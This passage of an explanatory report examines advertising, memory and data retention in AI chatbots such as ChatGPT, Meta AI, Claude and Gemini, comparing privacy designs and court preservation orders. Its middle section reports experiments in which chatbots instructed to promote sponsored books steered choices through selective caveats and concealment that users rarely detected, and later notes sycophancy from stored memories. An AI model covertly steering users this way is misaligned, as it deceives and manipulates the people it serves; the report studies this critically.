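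OpenAI revised its American privacy policy on 30 April 2026, and the trade publication PPC Land (2026) reported that the new version allows advertisers to send it information about users' purchases. OpenAI could compare what people discussed, which version of an advertisement they saw and whether they bought anything, then use the results to adjust its targeting, as Facebook does. It hasn't published such an analysis.

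OpenAI's published results don't show how much personal data adds to an advertisement's effect, because they don't compare personalized advertisements with ones chosen from the current conversation alone. *OpenAI Launches Visual Ads in ChatGPT* (2026), which retells a company announcement, reports that WeightWatchers' cost per new customer attributed to ChatGPT advertisements was 15.3% below its benchmark for paid search. Those customers may include people who would have joined anyway. A measurement company also found that advertising on ChatGPT produced additional sales for the wellness brand Dose, which is better evidence that the advertisements changed behaviour.

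### From choosing advertisements to rewriting them

ChatGPT's ad system has changed since its launch. In February, OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) explained that when several advertisers matched a conversation, the most relevant would appear first. The current help page lists advertisers' bids as a factor alongside relevance. By August, advertisers could also use custom audiences, which in online advertising are usually lists of people the advertiser already knows something about.

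Since the end of October, software can also rewrite an advertisement's title, description and other elements in real time to fit a conversation, according to Engage's *ChatGPT Ads, l’AI modifica automaticamente le creatività pubblicitarie in base alle conversazioni* (2026). These changes are now on by default, though advertisers can opt out (Southern, *ChatGPT Ads Turns On Automatic Ad Changes By Default*, 2026). The second practice in the table is therefore in commercial use, at least for details from the current conversation. It is unknown whether it makes the advertisements more persuasive. In the field experiment by El Fraihi and colleagues, rewording advertisements for demographic groups did not significantly increase engagement overall, but a question the user has just asked is a much better guide to what she wants than her age or gender.

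OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI*, from September, introduced a test of Sponsored Agents, chatbots that a business pays for and users can talk to after clicking an advertisement. The test involves some American advertisers. *챗GPT 광고, 배너 넘어 '대화형'으로⋯오픈AI, 후원 에이전트 시험* (최, 2026), an article for the South Korean news site iNews24, reports that OpenAI labels these conversations as advertising and keeps them separate from ChatGPT's answers and the user's earlier chats.

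The teacher would know she was talking to a leasing company's agent, and the agent would not have her history. But she might well tell it about her divorce and salary, for the same reason she told ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's help page, advertisers see the messages that users send them through an advertisement. A conversation with a sponsored agent could therefore give a business personal details that it would not get from ChatGPT.

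### Advertising based on chats with Meta AI

In October 2025, Meta announced that from 16 December it would use people's conversations with its assistant, Meta AI, to help choose the posts and advertisements they saw on apps such as Facebook and Instagram. For example, somebody who had talked to the assistant about hiking might later see an advertisement for boots. The company said it would not use conversations about religion, health, politics, sexual orientation and some other sensitive subjects for this purpose.

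Meta did not initially use conversations with Meta AI to select advertisements in the European Union, the United Kingdom or South Korea. Elsewhere, users had no setting to exclude their conversations entirely, although they could adjust which advertisements they saw.

A ChatGPT user sees an advertisement below the conversation that prompted it, and can often guess the connection. On Meta's apps, an advertisement based on a chatbot conversation may appear days later, between a friend's photographs. Users are less likely to connect it with what they told the chatbot, so they have less chance to be skeptical of it or to become more careful about what they disclose. It is also harder to estimate how much the conversations add to Meta's ad targeting, because Meta already knows a lot about people from what they read, watch and click on.

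### When the chatbot itself does the selling

The third practice, steering the assistant's recommendation, has the strongest experimental evidence of an effect. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports two experiments in which 2,012 Americans who read e-books each chose a book from a catalogue of 5,495. Software randomly designated a fifth of the books as sponsored. Participants used either an ordinary search page or a chatbot based on one of five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5.

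There were five versions, with about 400 people each:

| Version | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page with sponsored books at the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that listed a sponsored book first but described all books neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to promote sponsored books | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with "Sponsored" labels and a warning beforehand | 55.5% | 35.1% |
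| Chatbot with instructions to promote sponsored books and conceal that it was doing so | 40.7% | 9.5% |

The difference between 61.2% and 22.4% reflects two changes, from search to chat and from placement to persuasion. The two unlabelled chatbots that did not conceal anything had the same interface, so the 34-point difference between them is a better measure of persuasion. Talking to a chatbot made little difference unless the model was instructed to sell. None of the five models was significantly more persuasive than the others.

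The models promoted sponsored books partly by saying less about the others. In the version with the 61.2% figure, descriptions of sponsored books averaged 67 words longer than those of other books, and the models often added caveats to unsponsored books. People chose sponsored books more often in conversations with more of these caveats. Outright false claims were rare, so a rule against lying would not prevent most of this behaviour. A model can truthfully mention a slow opening chapter in one book and leave it out for another.

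With labels, the share of people who chose a sponsored book fell by 5.7 percentage points, which was less than the researchers had predicted and not statistically significant. The published standard errors imply a confidence interval from a fall of about 12.5 points to a rise of about 1, so labels could still have a moderate benefit. The labelled version was part of the second experiment, which ran two weeks after the first. More than half of the participants still chose a sponsored book after a warning, and some models presented sponsorship as a sign of quality.

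Participants first reported whether they had noticed any bias, and those who had then picked out the books they thought the system had favoured. The detection score is the average share of those picks that were sponsored, counting people who noticed nothing as zero. The score for the concealing chatbot was 9.5%, although 14.6% of participants noticed some bias, compared with 22.3% for the chatbot that promoted books openly but without labels. Concealment also reduced sponsored choices by about 20 points.

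Participants were about as likely in every version to keep their book when offered a dollar instead, and Salvi and colleagues argue from this that they were genuinely convinced. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because between 61% and 70% of people took the dollar although the books cost $7.40 on average, so most of them cannot have wanted their book very much. When the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, the share who kept theirs fell by about 5 percentage points in each of the persuading versions, or roughly one in seven of the people who had first kept it.

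The study's conditions also favoured the seller. The book was free, participants had agreed not to look up other information about it, and a poor choice would waste only a few hours of reading. People leasing a car have more reason to compare offers.

The experiments show that a chatbot instructed to sell can redirect many low-stakes choices, mostly without people noticing. They don't show how much personal information contributed. Every persuading chatbot could respond to what readers said about their tastes, so there was no generic pitch for comparison. The models used personalization much more often for sponsored books than for others, and it was associated with more choices of sponsored books. But the researchers didn't assign personalization at random, and it may be easier to find a suitable book for a reader who describes her tastes in detail.

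Random sponsorship also meant that the promoted book was often a poor match for the reader. A real advertiser could use her profile to promote books she was already likely to enjoy. This might increase sales further, but it would also make the advice less harmful to her.

### The case for advertising and the case against

OpenAI's main argument for advertising is that it helps fund free and low-cost versions of ChatGPT, which the company says would otherwise be slower or more limited. More than a billion people use ChatGPT each week, many of them without paying. Users who do not want advertisements can pay for a subscription without them, or turn them off in the free version and get fewer messages. In March 2026, OpenAI reported that advertising had not affected its measures of users' trust and that people rarely dismissed the advertisements.

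Those measures come from OpenAI, and they are a limited test of the objection because a user can trust ChatGPT as much as before even when an advertisement exploits something she told it.

The former OpenAI researcher Zoë Hitzig resigned over the policy in February and explained why in the *New York Times*. She wrote that people had told ChatGPT about their illnesses, relationships and religious beliefs partly because they thought it had no ulterior motive, and she worried that advertising based on a record of these disclosures could manipulate them in ways nobody knows how to prevent. She did not object to advertising itself and expected the first advertisements to follow OpenAI's principles, but she thought the need for revenue would put pressure on later ones. PPC Land summarizes her comparison with Facebook's early advertising decisions and treats the April privacy policy as the kind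 of gradual step she had predicted.

Hitzig's prediction of growing commercial pressure looks sound so far. Within nine months, OpenAI had added purchase data, custom audiences, automatic rewriting and sponsored agents. Her fear that the company would override its own rules remains unconfirmed. None of these additions shows that OpenAI has broken its promise to keep advertisers from influencing ChatGPT's answers, which is the promise that matters most given the book experiments.

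The dispute is therefore largely about whether the separation between answers and advertisements will last. A provider could weaken it without any advertiser's involvement by training its model to steer conversations towards shopping, where advertisers bid more, even if the model favoured no particular product. OpenAI says that it doesn't optimize for time spent and puts trust ahead of revenue, but users can't check this themselves. They would depend less on such promises if, for example, advertising software had no access to the chatbot's memory.

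Anthropic, by contrast, announced in February 2026 that its assistant, Claude, would remain free of advertisements, with no sponsored links beside conversations and no influence from advertisers on its answers. The company relies on subscriptions and business customers. Aesop Academy (2026), an educational site about AI, still described it in May as deliberately staying out of consumer advertising. Under this policy, advertisers have no interest in what users disclose, but a company that sells subscriptions still gains when people come to depend on its product. Paying customers or investors must also cover the cost of free access.

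Outside researchers could test part of OpenAI's promise. They could ask ChatGPT the same shopping questions from similar accounts in places where a company is and isn't advertising, and count how often it recommends that company. If the true recommendation rates were 20% without advertising and 23% with it, about 2,900 answers from each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Software could collect that many cheaply. To find out whether personal information makes any steering worse, the researchers would need to repeat the test with accounts that had disclosed a debt, a divorce or an illness and accounts that hadn't.

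## Memory and profile designs that limit tailoring

If advertising software has no access to a chatbot's memory, it can't use a user's past mention of her divorce to choose an advertisement. A provider can also limit tailoring by designing the chatbot to ask for less personal information, store less of it, make fewer inferences, or keep what she said about her budget out of a conversation about her health.

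Memory controls can't stop a chatbot from tailoring its arguments to the current conversation, because it has to read the user's messages to answer them. They also don't weaken generic arguments, which need no information about the user. In the British experiments on political persuasion, personal information from survey answers increased the effect of a conversation by only about 5%. If memories add no more than that, erasing all of them would leave chatbots nearly as persuasive. Memory controls could matter more for decisions on which people have very different objections, such as whether to take out a loan. Many people will also want them for privacy.

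### Disclosing less in the first place

A chatbot could ask only for information it needs for the task. To advise on sleeping pills, it might ask how long the person has had trouble sleeping and what other medicines she takes, but not where she works. In the randomized trial by Zhan and colleagues, chatbots with no instruction to collect personal data obtained almost none, which suggests that limiting questions this way would reduce disclosure.

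A rule against asking personal questions would still leave the system with everything people volunteer, which is a great deal in ordinary use. Omitting an irrelevant question would do little harm, but relevance is hard to judge in advance. If a woman says she can't sleep, a question about her partner could be intrusive, or it could uncover the reason.

Dash and colleagues built a tool, Attribution Shield, that helps users disclose less. It predicts what ChatGPT would store from a message, warns the user if the entry would be sensitive, and suggests a more general wording. For example, "I really need to quit smoking cannabis" becomes a question about strategies for quitting cannabis.

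The researchers built versions of the tool with three openly available models, using examples from only five of their participants. Each prediction took less than half a second. Two of the researchers compared predicted entries with the ones ChatGPT had stored and rated about four-fifths as very similar.

The researchers tested the rewordings on about 36 messages. GPT-4o judged that 94% to 100% of the new versions, depending on how the researchers had adapted the model, tied the request less closely to the user. Two of the researchers judged that ChatGPT's reply stayed useful in 87% to 91% of cases. GPT-4o was not an independent judge, because it had also written the example rewordings that the tool learned from. Removing the earlier conversation also made little difference to the replies, so the questions may have needed little personal context. Somebody asking whether her symptoms suggest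 diabetes would lose more by leaving out her age and test results.

Nobody outside the research team tried the tool, so it is unknown whether people would tolerate a warning before sending a message. A reworded message also still contains clues about the sender, since most people who ask how to quit cannabis probably use it. In Zaman and Garimella's study, a model could often infer gender and country even after the researchers removed explicit self-descriptions.

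### Memory off unless chosen

A provider can also limit storage by saving nothing until the user asks. This would have changed most of the profiles that Dash and colleagues examined, because only 25 of the 80 people appear to have asked ChatGPT to remember anything. Users might make more requests if they knew that ChatGPT would otherwise remember nothing.

The five-day trial of relationship advice is the best test on people of a chatbot without memory. Participants whose chatbot had no memory increased their disclosures more slowly than the others, but felt just as close to it. Turning memory off therefore seems unlikely to stop people from becoming attached to a chatbot. The trial didn't test whether turning memory off makes people harder to persuade.

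The loss of usefulness may be small for many questions. The 87 participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* had no clear preference for answers that used their memories. Even when the prompt told the model to use memories only if they would meaningfully improve the answer, participants preferred the answer with memory 43.3% of the time and the one without it 40.6%. Preferences depended more on the model. With ordinary instructions, people preferred Claude Opus 5's answers with memory (48.1% against 36.5%) but Gemini 3.1 Pro's without it (59.5% against 30.7%).

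But the study excluded questions that depended on an earlier conversation, where memory is most useful. Someone halfway through a legal dispute, for example, would notice the lack of memory every day.

### What four chatbots offer

Most large providers turn memory on by default. Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* says that memory starts on for individual Claude accounts, free and paid. Gemini's memory of past chats is also on by default, according to Google's *Gemini launches new personalisation features in the UK*. The *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* lists consent as Google's legal basis for this feature in the European Union and the United Kingdom. In March 2026, Meta described an assistant that saves relevant details without being asked and shows a "Memory updated" notice when it does. OpenAI's help page doesn't specify whether memory starts on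 for ordinary ChatGPT accounts.

| | ChatGPT | Claude | Gemini | Meta AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory at the start | Not specified for personal accounts | On for individual accounts | On where available; Gmail and other apps only if the user connects them | Automatic saving; help pages describe no off switch |
| Sensitive topics | Can enter memory if the user mentions them | Off unless the user turns them on | Replies may draw on them | Some require an explicit request |
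| Viewing and correcting | Editable summary, which may be incomplete | Editable list of topics | Editable summary | List from which users can delete details |
| A chat without stored memories | Temporary chat set to "Unpersonalized" | Switch before the first message | Switch for users of Personal Intelligence | None described |
| Use in advertising | Past chats and memory, if the user allows personalization | No advertisements | Google doesn't use Gemini chats to show advertisements | Chats help choose advertisements in most regions, apart from listed sensitive topics |

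The controls in the table are less simple than they look. If a Gemini user turns off Personal Intelligence for one chat, it turns back on for the next, and Gemini can still use the unpersonalized chat to tailor later ones. Meta says that a detail deleted from Meta AI's memory may reappear if the user has discussed it recently. Meta AI also uses people's age and gender, along with interests inferred from their activity on Meta's apps, so it would still have a profile of a user who deleted every memory.

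Memory defaults also change. In August 2026, Anthropic said each Claude project had a separate memory. By November, Claude also used a person's general memory inside projects and could use project memory outside them. Users who want full separation must now turn off a setting called "Use account memory". Someone who chose to discuss her divorce in a project because its memory was separate may not have noticed the change.

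### Correcting the profile

Showing people each stored fact and inferred trait lets them remove mistakes before they affect a reply. Loomba and Leong (2026), in *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Chat*, give the example of someone with a gluten allergy who asks where to buy a sponge cake for a friend. The software might wrongly infer that she can eat gluten, which would affect later recommendations.

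Correcting a profile makes advice more accurate, but it may also make persuasion more effective. In the earlier example of a city that wants to charge drivers, residents who corrected the campaign's guesses would nearly double its gain from tailoring, from 1.1 points to 2. For someone who wants to limit tailoring, deleting entries is a better option than correcting them.

ChatGPT's memory summary has an option labelled "Don't mention this again". OpenAI says this reduces future references to a detail but doesn't delete the chat, file or email that the detail came from. To remove a saved memory entirely, the user must delete the entry, the chat in which she first mentioned it and any other copies. OpenAI's wording leaves open whether a detail that ChatGPT has stopped mentioning can still affect its advice.

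No experiment described here tested how often people review their profiles or what they change. An editable list does little for people who never open it, and people who review a summary can't fully correct it if it leaves out details.

### Storing only what people said

Software could store stated facts and discard inferred traits. Developers using the extraction prompt described earlier could do this easily by keeping only the attributes with the highest confidence scores. In the ChatGPT data, the rule would have removed up to 23% of entries, the share that GPT-4o judged to be inferred, weakly supported or unsupported.

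This rule would stop a guess from being recorded as fact, but the model could still guess again. If the teacher's profile records a divorce and a single income, a model can infer that money is tight each time it writes a reply. The rule also wouldn't affect stored opinions that the user did express, such as those in MIST, which made models more likely to adopt the user's mistake. It would make chatbots somewhat less convenient, since they couldn't store an unstated preference for short answers. No one appears to have tested this rule on people.

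Memory systems can also avoid storing sensitive information. By default, Claude doesn't save topics such as health, religion, politics and ethnicity. The drawback of this default is that a user with a gluten allergy must mention it each time she wants a recipe. Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* adds that Claude never stores some information, including criminal history and immigration status, even for users who turn sensitive topics on.

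Such a filter can miss sensitive details. The donated histories showed that ChatGPT's earlier memory stored some despite a similar rule. Related details can also reveal what a filter removes. For example, software that refuses to store "has diabetes" might still store "avoids sugar" or "needs to eat at regular times".

The choice of topics also matters. Neither Anthropic's examples of sensitive subjects nor the topics that Meta (2025) excludes from advertising include debt or divorce. Such lists mostly cover facts that could expose people to discrimination. A lender who wanted to sell the teacher a loan would gain more from knowing that she has one salary and dreads paperwork than from knowing her religion.

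### Keeping information in its context

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's privacy theory of contextual integrity helps explain why an accurate memory can still be misused. She argues that information should flow according to the norms of the setting in which someone shared it, and that who receives it and on what terms matter more than whether it is secret. For example, a patient expects her doctor to tell a specialist about her depression, but not to tell her employer.

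CIMemories, a 2025 benchmark, tests whether models respect such norms when they use memory. It gives a model an invented person's profile and a task, such as applying for a bank loan or writing to a landlord. According to *Privacy Collapse* (2026), the benchmark labels whether sharing each personal detail is appropriate for each task. Pulipaka and colleagues put the number of details at 147. *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (Hannoon, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) cites violation rates of up to 69%. Training can worsen the problem. *Privacy Collapse* reports that a model fine-tuned to be helpful may volunteer details such as an inheritance dispute in a visa application.

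CIMemories tests whether a model reveals personal details to other people. When a model uses those details to persuade the person who shared them, it reveals nothing new. But a teacher who mentioned her divorce to get help with a budget might reasonably object if the chatbot brought it up while recommending a lease. A model could therefore do well on CIMemories and still use private information to persuade.

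One way to respect context is to separate memories by subject. Hannoon and colleagues tested a mild version of this on seven models, using questions from PersistBench. They grouped the memories under headings such as health, finance and employment instead of giving the models a single list. When software could adapt the headings to each user, the share of answers in which a memory from one part of life intruded on another fell by 8.8 percentage points on average, from 56.2% to about 47%. The models also became slightly better at using helpful memories. A fixed set of 11 headings reduced the share of answers with intrusions by 5.7 points, and a version with subheadings reduced it by only 4.2.

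Sycophancy fell only slightly, from 96.5% to about 95%, similar to the drop when another model chose the relevant memories. The profiles contained at most 16 memories on average, so the results may not apply to profiles with hundreds. Headings worked less well for memories that belong to several subjects, such as a divorce.

Headings can help the model identify relevant memories, but it still receives them all. Strict separation keeps unrelated memories out of its input. With ChatGPT's project-only memory, chats inside a project can't draw on chats outside it, and chats outside can't draw on those inside. A teacher who discussed her divorce only in such a project could ask about cars elsewhere without the divorce affecting the answer, but she would have to explain her budget again. She would also have to decide where each conversation belongs before starting it.

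Software can instead search all memories and give the model only those similar to the question. When Hannoon and colleagues tried this, intrusions fell to 24.4%, but the models failed to use helpful memories 71.3% of the time, up from 23.3%. The details that matter most to a question often don't resemble it, such as an allergy mentioned months ago when the user asks about restaurants.

All of these tests measured models' answers to invented users. They don't show whether separating the memories a system stores about real people changes what those people believe or buy.

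### Barring memory from sales and politics

A provider could let a chatbot remember freely but forbid certain uses of the memory, such as targeting advertisements. A user who likes the chatbot to remember her tastes when she asks for recipes would keep that benefit, and the only change for her would be that some advertisements were less relevant.

OpenAI places a few limits on tailored advertising in ChatGPT. Users can stop the advertising software from using past chats and memory, temporary chats show no advertisements, and the company currently accepts no political advertisements. Even when a user has blocked access to memory, stored details might reach the advertising software through ChatGPT's replies. Google currently doesn't use Gemini chats to show advertisements and promises to tell users clearly if that changes.

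The British and Polish experiments in effect tested this rule on people by comparing political chatbots that had a profile with ones that didn't. Withholding the profile reduced persuasion only slightly in Britain, and the smaller Polish experiment could not establish any difference. On this evidence, the rule would leave political chatbots nearly as persuasive as before. But the profiles came from surveys, so a rule against using months of conversation might have a larger effect.

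There is no comparable test for sales. OpenAI could run one by randomly switching off the use of memory for some of the people who allow it, then comparing their purchases with those of the rest.

Sales and political contexts are also difficult to define. An advertising auction is easy to identify, and so is a system prompt that instructs a model to promote a product. But when the teacher asks whether to lease or buy, an ordinary answer will also favour one option. A rule that barred memory from every reply that might influence a purchase would remove it from much of the advice people want it for.

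### Showing which memories shaped a reply

Some chatbots show the stored information used in a reply. This leaves the tailoring in place but lets the user discount it, with almost no loss of usefulness. ChatGPT lists sources below some replies, which can include past chats, memories, files and emails, and users can mark a source as irrelevant.

These displays can be incomplete or wrong. OpenAI warns that the list may not show every factor that influenced a reply. Google says Gemini "will try" to identify the connected sources it used, and warns in *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps* that its label for saved information sometimes appears by mistake.

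A complete list of the memories that affected a reply may be impossible, because a memory can affect a reply that never mentions it. In *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*, Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to predict whether Claude Opus 4.6's context contained particular memories, such as a health condition, from its routine replies. The classifier detected the memory in about 64% of cases where it was present, and gave a false positive in about 32% of cases where it was absent. A language model that only looked for the information in the text detected 8%, with 2% false positives. Checking a reply for personal details therefore can't establish that memory had no effect on it. But the differences between replies could be as trivial as their length or formatting, so the study doesn't show that hidden memories persuade anyone.

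In the studies described earlier, neither warnings about microtargeting nor labels on sponsored books clearly protected people, but those studies did not display stored memories.

Google's Gemini has a more useful control, which lets people with Personal Intelligence regenerate a personalized reply without personalization. If the teacher's chatbot recommends a lease with her profile and a used car without it, she can ask what made the difference. Replies also vary by chance, so she might need to generate each version more than once.

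### The designs compared

The ratings below are for evidence that a design limits persuasion, or an earlier step that persuasion could depend on.

| Design | Step interrupted | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Asking only for what the task needs | Disclosure | Moderate: a randomized trial found much less disclosure, but didn't measure persuasion |
| Attribution Shield | Disclosure | Weak: about 36 reworded messages and no trial with users |
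| Memory off unless chosen | Storage | Moderate for disclosure, which grew more slowly without memory; untested for persuasion |
| Showing entries for correction | Storage of errors | None; accurate corrections could improve tailoring |
| Storing stated facts only | Storage of inferred traits | None |
| Not storing sensitive topics | Storage | Weak: ChatGPT's earlier memory often broke a similar rule |
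| Separate memories by topic or project | Retrieval | Weak: headings helped somewhat in tests with invented users |
| Passing on only similar memories | Retrieval | Weak: fewer intrusions in the same tests, but a large loss of useful memories |
| Barring memory from political persuasion | Tailoring | Strong that withholding survey profiles has a small effect; untested for memory |
| Barring memory from advertising | Tailoring | None published |
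| Showing which memories shaped a reply | The user's response to the message | Weak: related warnings had small or uncertain effects |

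## Keeping less data through retention limits and private processing

Memory settings control what a chatbot may use, but they don't delete past conversations. If the teacher turns off ChatGPT's memory, her messages about the divorce stay in her account, and OpenAI warns that ChatGPT may form new memories from them if she turns memory on again. Deleting conversations sooner would leave the chatbot less to draw on. Users can also prevent a provider from receiving personal details in a form it can read.

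### What happens to a deleted chat

Suppose the teacher uses the free version of ChatGPT, lets OpenAI train models on her chats and has personalized advertising turned on. When she deletes the conversation about her budget, it disappears from her account at once, and according to OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, the company schedules it for permanent deletion within 30 days. If she had only archived it, OpenAI would have kept it.

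Other records of the conversation can remain after she deletes it. If ChatGPT saved her budget spreadsheet to her file library, she has to delete that copy separately. She also has to delete any saved memory, such as "User budgets on a single income", and OpenAI may keep a log of the memory for up to 30 days after she deletes it, for safety and debugging.

OpenAI keeps a history of the advertisements she has seen and a list of topics it uses to help choose new ones. She can clear both, and OpenAI then stops using them, though they may stay on its servers for up to 30 days. Clearing them doesn't affect her chats. The help page doesn't specify whether deleting a chat removes a topic that came from it. If the topic remains, one such as "personal loans" could influence which advertisements she sees long after she deletes the chat.

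OpenAI's *US privacy policy* (2026) allows the company to keep data longer for security, safety or legal reasons, for example when it has banned an account for breaking its rules, and sets no maximum period. A conversation about a household budget is unlikely to be kept longer for these reasons. The retention page mentions backups only in its guidance for business customers, whose deleted library files may remain in backups for up to 30 more days.

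The teacher also allowed training, which creates a larger exception. If OpenAI de-identified her chat (removed details that show whose it is) and separated it from her account before she deleted it, OpenAI can keep the de-identified copy past the 30-day deadline.

Training on the copy would then slightly change the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. Loomba and Leong explain that staff can usually search the information an application saves about users by person, while the contents of a trained model are opaque. A company can delete one customer's row from a database, but it has no comparable way to find how one conversation changed the weights.

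Models sometimes memorize training text. Researchers can measure this by planting invented records, known as canaries, in the training data and testing whether the finished model reveals them. *Exploring The Empirical Privacy Landscape of Synthetic Data* (2026) used canaries to study whether rewriting records before training reduces leakage. Telling the rewriting model to protect privacy improved the results with every rewriting model the researchers compared, and GPT-5.5 protected privacy best. Adding a step that summarized the records did not consistently improve the results.

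The weights are probably the least useful of these traces for persuading the teacher herself. Even a model that had memorized her sentence about the divorce couldn't connect it to her account when she asked about a car. A company could get more use from de-identified chats by studying thousands of them to learn which arguments tend to work on recently divorced people, then using those arguments on anyone who mentions a divorce. None of the providers' policies described here mentions doing this.

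### How long three providers keep chats

The table covers the consumer versions of three chatbots. It draws on OpenAI's pages, Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* and Google's privacy notice for Gemini.

| | ChatGPT | Claude | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chats | Until the user deletes them | No automatic limit given | 18 months by default; users can choose 3 months, 36 months or no limit |
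| After the user deletes a chat | Up to 30 days, with exceptions | Up to 30 days, with exceptions | No single period given; chats that human reviewers have seen stay for up to 3 years |
| Temporary chats | Up to 30 days | No separate period given | 72 hours |
| If the user permits training | De-identified copies can outlast deletion, with no limit given | De-identified data for up to 5 years | Human reviewers may see some chats, which Google then keeps for up to 3 years |
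| Chats flagged for breaking the rules | No limit given | Up to 2 years, and safety scores for up to 7 | No limit given |

Anthropic, which introduced the five-year retention period in 2025, keeps data much longer if users let it train on their chats. Anthropic's *Updates to our consumer terms* (2025) gave existing users until 8 October of that year to choose whether to allow training. After that date, they had to choose before they could continue using Claude. If a user later withdraws permission or deletes a chat, Anthropic does not use the data in future training, but the data stays in models already trained and in training runs already begun.

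Google disconnects chats from users' accounts before outside reviewers see them. This makes it harder for a reviewer to identify the user, but Google also gives it as the reason for not deleting those chats when the user deletes her history. A Gemini user can avoid this kind of review by turning off a setting called Keep Activity, though human reviewers may still read her chats for safety reasons. With the setting off, Google saves future chats for only 72 hours and doesn't train on them unless she sends feedback. However, new chats aren't saved in her history, and she loses access to some connected apps.

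Sending feedback can make a company keep a conversation much longer. Anthropic keeps feedback data for five years. When a Gemini user with Keep Activity off sends feedback, Google may also collect up to 24 hours of her chats and keep them for up to three years. Someone who presses thumbs-down because a chatbot mishandled a question about her illness could therefore cause that sensitive conversation to be stored for years.

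Temporary chats are better at keeping a disclosure out of future conversations than at preventing tailoring in the current one. OpenAI's *Temporary chat in ChatGPT* explains that a temporary chat creates no memories but can still use existing ones if the user selects the personalized version.

### What shorter retention does to persuasion

The teacher mentions her divorce in spring and asks about a car lease in October. If the provider deletes everything after 30 days, or after three months, the chatbot can't use that information unless she mentions the divorce again. Under Gemini's default 18-month limit, the original chat would still be stored. If she revealed one useful detail a week, a 30-day limit would leave about four on record, compared with about 78 under an 18-month limit.

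Going by Zaman and Garimella's results, short retention periods would do more to prevent inferences that need a long conversation history, such as age, than those that need only a few conversations, such as gender.

Deleting chats after a set period also does little if software has already turned them into a profile that has no deletion date. To limit tailoring, a provider would have to delete the memories, inferred traits and advertising topics on the same schedule as the chats. Some people would then lose continuity they value, such as a chatbot's record of a long illness.

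Shorter retention also limits what other companies can obtain. OpenAI's US privacy policy allows it to transfer personal data to a successor in a sale, reorganization or bankruptcy. A new owner with a greater need for advertising revenue could do much more with ten years of conversations than with one month.

No experiment appears to have tested whether shorter retention makes people harder to persuade. In the British political experiments, removing survey profiles made little difference, so shorter retention may well have little effect on political opinions too.

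### The order to preserve deleted chats

In 2025, a copyright lawsuit prevented OpenAI from deleting chats as it had promised. The *New York Times* and other news organizations had sued OpenAI for using their articles and wanted ChatGPT's replies as evidence. In January, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang refused to make the company keep everything, but asked whether it could separate or anonymize the chats that users had asked it to delete. OpenAI objected, citing users' wishes and privacy laws around the world.

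On 13 May, Wang (2025) noted in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation* that OpenAI still hadn't said whether it would preserve those chats without a court order. She directed OpenAI to keep, from then on, all output logs it would otherwise delete, even if a user had requested deletion or a privacy law required it.

The order covered free users, most paying individuals and small teams, according to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025). It also covered businesses that used OpenAI's models in their own products, unless they had a zero data retention agreement, under which OpenAI stores neither the prompts nor the replies. ChatGPT's Enterprise and Edu customers were exempt. OpenAI could therefore still have been storing a chat about a pregnancy in July 2025, even if the user had deleted it in June and expected it to be gone.

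The two sides agreed to end the arrangement that autumn. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) released OpenAI from its ongoing duty to preserve logs as of 26 September. OpenAI still had to keep the logs it had already set aside, except those from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. It also had to continue preserving logs from accounts linked to websites that the news organizations had identified.

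The order threatened the secrecy of chats much more than people's ability to resist persuasion. OpenAI put the preserved chats in a separate store that only a small legal and security team could open, and said it could use them only to meet legal obligations, which rules out using them to choose advertisements.

Later in the same litigation, in January 2026, District Judge Sidney Stein upheld orders requiring OpenAI to hand over 20 million chat logs, according to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*. OpenAI had wanted to search for conversations involving the plaintiffs' work and produce only those. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) reports that Wang had considered users' privacy and found three safeguards sufficient: the reduction from tens of billions of logs to 20 million, de-identification, and a court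 order restricting how the parties could use the logs.

In July 2026, the news organizations asked the court to penalize OpenAI for allegedly hiding and destroying evidence (ABC News, *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI*, 2026). They also allege that OpenAI had collected about 78 million anonymized ChatGPT conversations for its own analysis before the lawsuit began (Сизов, *OpenAI приховував докази в судовому процесі щодо авторських прав ChatGPT*, 2026). If so, the collection illustrates how long de-identified copies can last once the ordinary deletion deadline no longer applies to them.

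The preservation order did not affect customers with zero data retention because their data had not been stored. But a provider can withdraw that option. Since 9 June 2026, Anthropic has required 30-day retention for its most capable models, including Claude Fable 5.2, on every platform that offers them. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* (2026) explains that some attacks become visible only across many requests, so the company has to store prompts long enough to compare them. Some organizations can still qualify for zero retention, but a clinic that doesn't would have to accept 30 days of storage for its patients' messages or use a less capable model.

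### Removing details on the user's device

Software on the user's own phone or computer can remove personal information from a message before sending it to a remote model, so the company never receives those details and can't retain them or hand them over. *LLM-Redactor* (2026), a comparison of eight techniques, describes the simplest version, in which a small program replaces names, email addresses and similar details with placeholders. The program puts the originals back when the reply arrives.

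This protects only the details that the program detects, and the chance of a miss grows with the number of details in a conversation. If a user's messages contain ten identifying details and the program has a 95% chance of catching each one, independently of the others, the chance that at least one reaches the provider is about 40% (1 − 0.95¹⁰).

Even perfect redaction of identifying details would do little against persuasion, because advertisers can tailor an argument to a person's situation without knowing who the person is. The teacher's message, "My divorce came through in March, so it's one salary now," contains no name or address. A redactor might replace "March", but the provider would still learn about the divorce and the single salary, the details a lender would use.

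A local model can go further and reword the message. In *Zero-Shot Privacy-Aware Text Rewriting via Iterative Tree Search* (2025), the user specifies what is private, such as her location or marital status, and a model running offline rewrites each message to remove or obscure it. She could have it hide the divorce, but she would need to know in advance which facts a persuader might exploit. Few people would think to list something like a dislike of paperwork.

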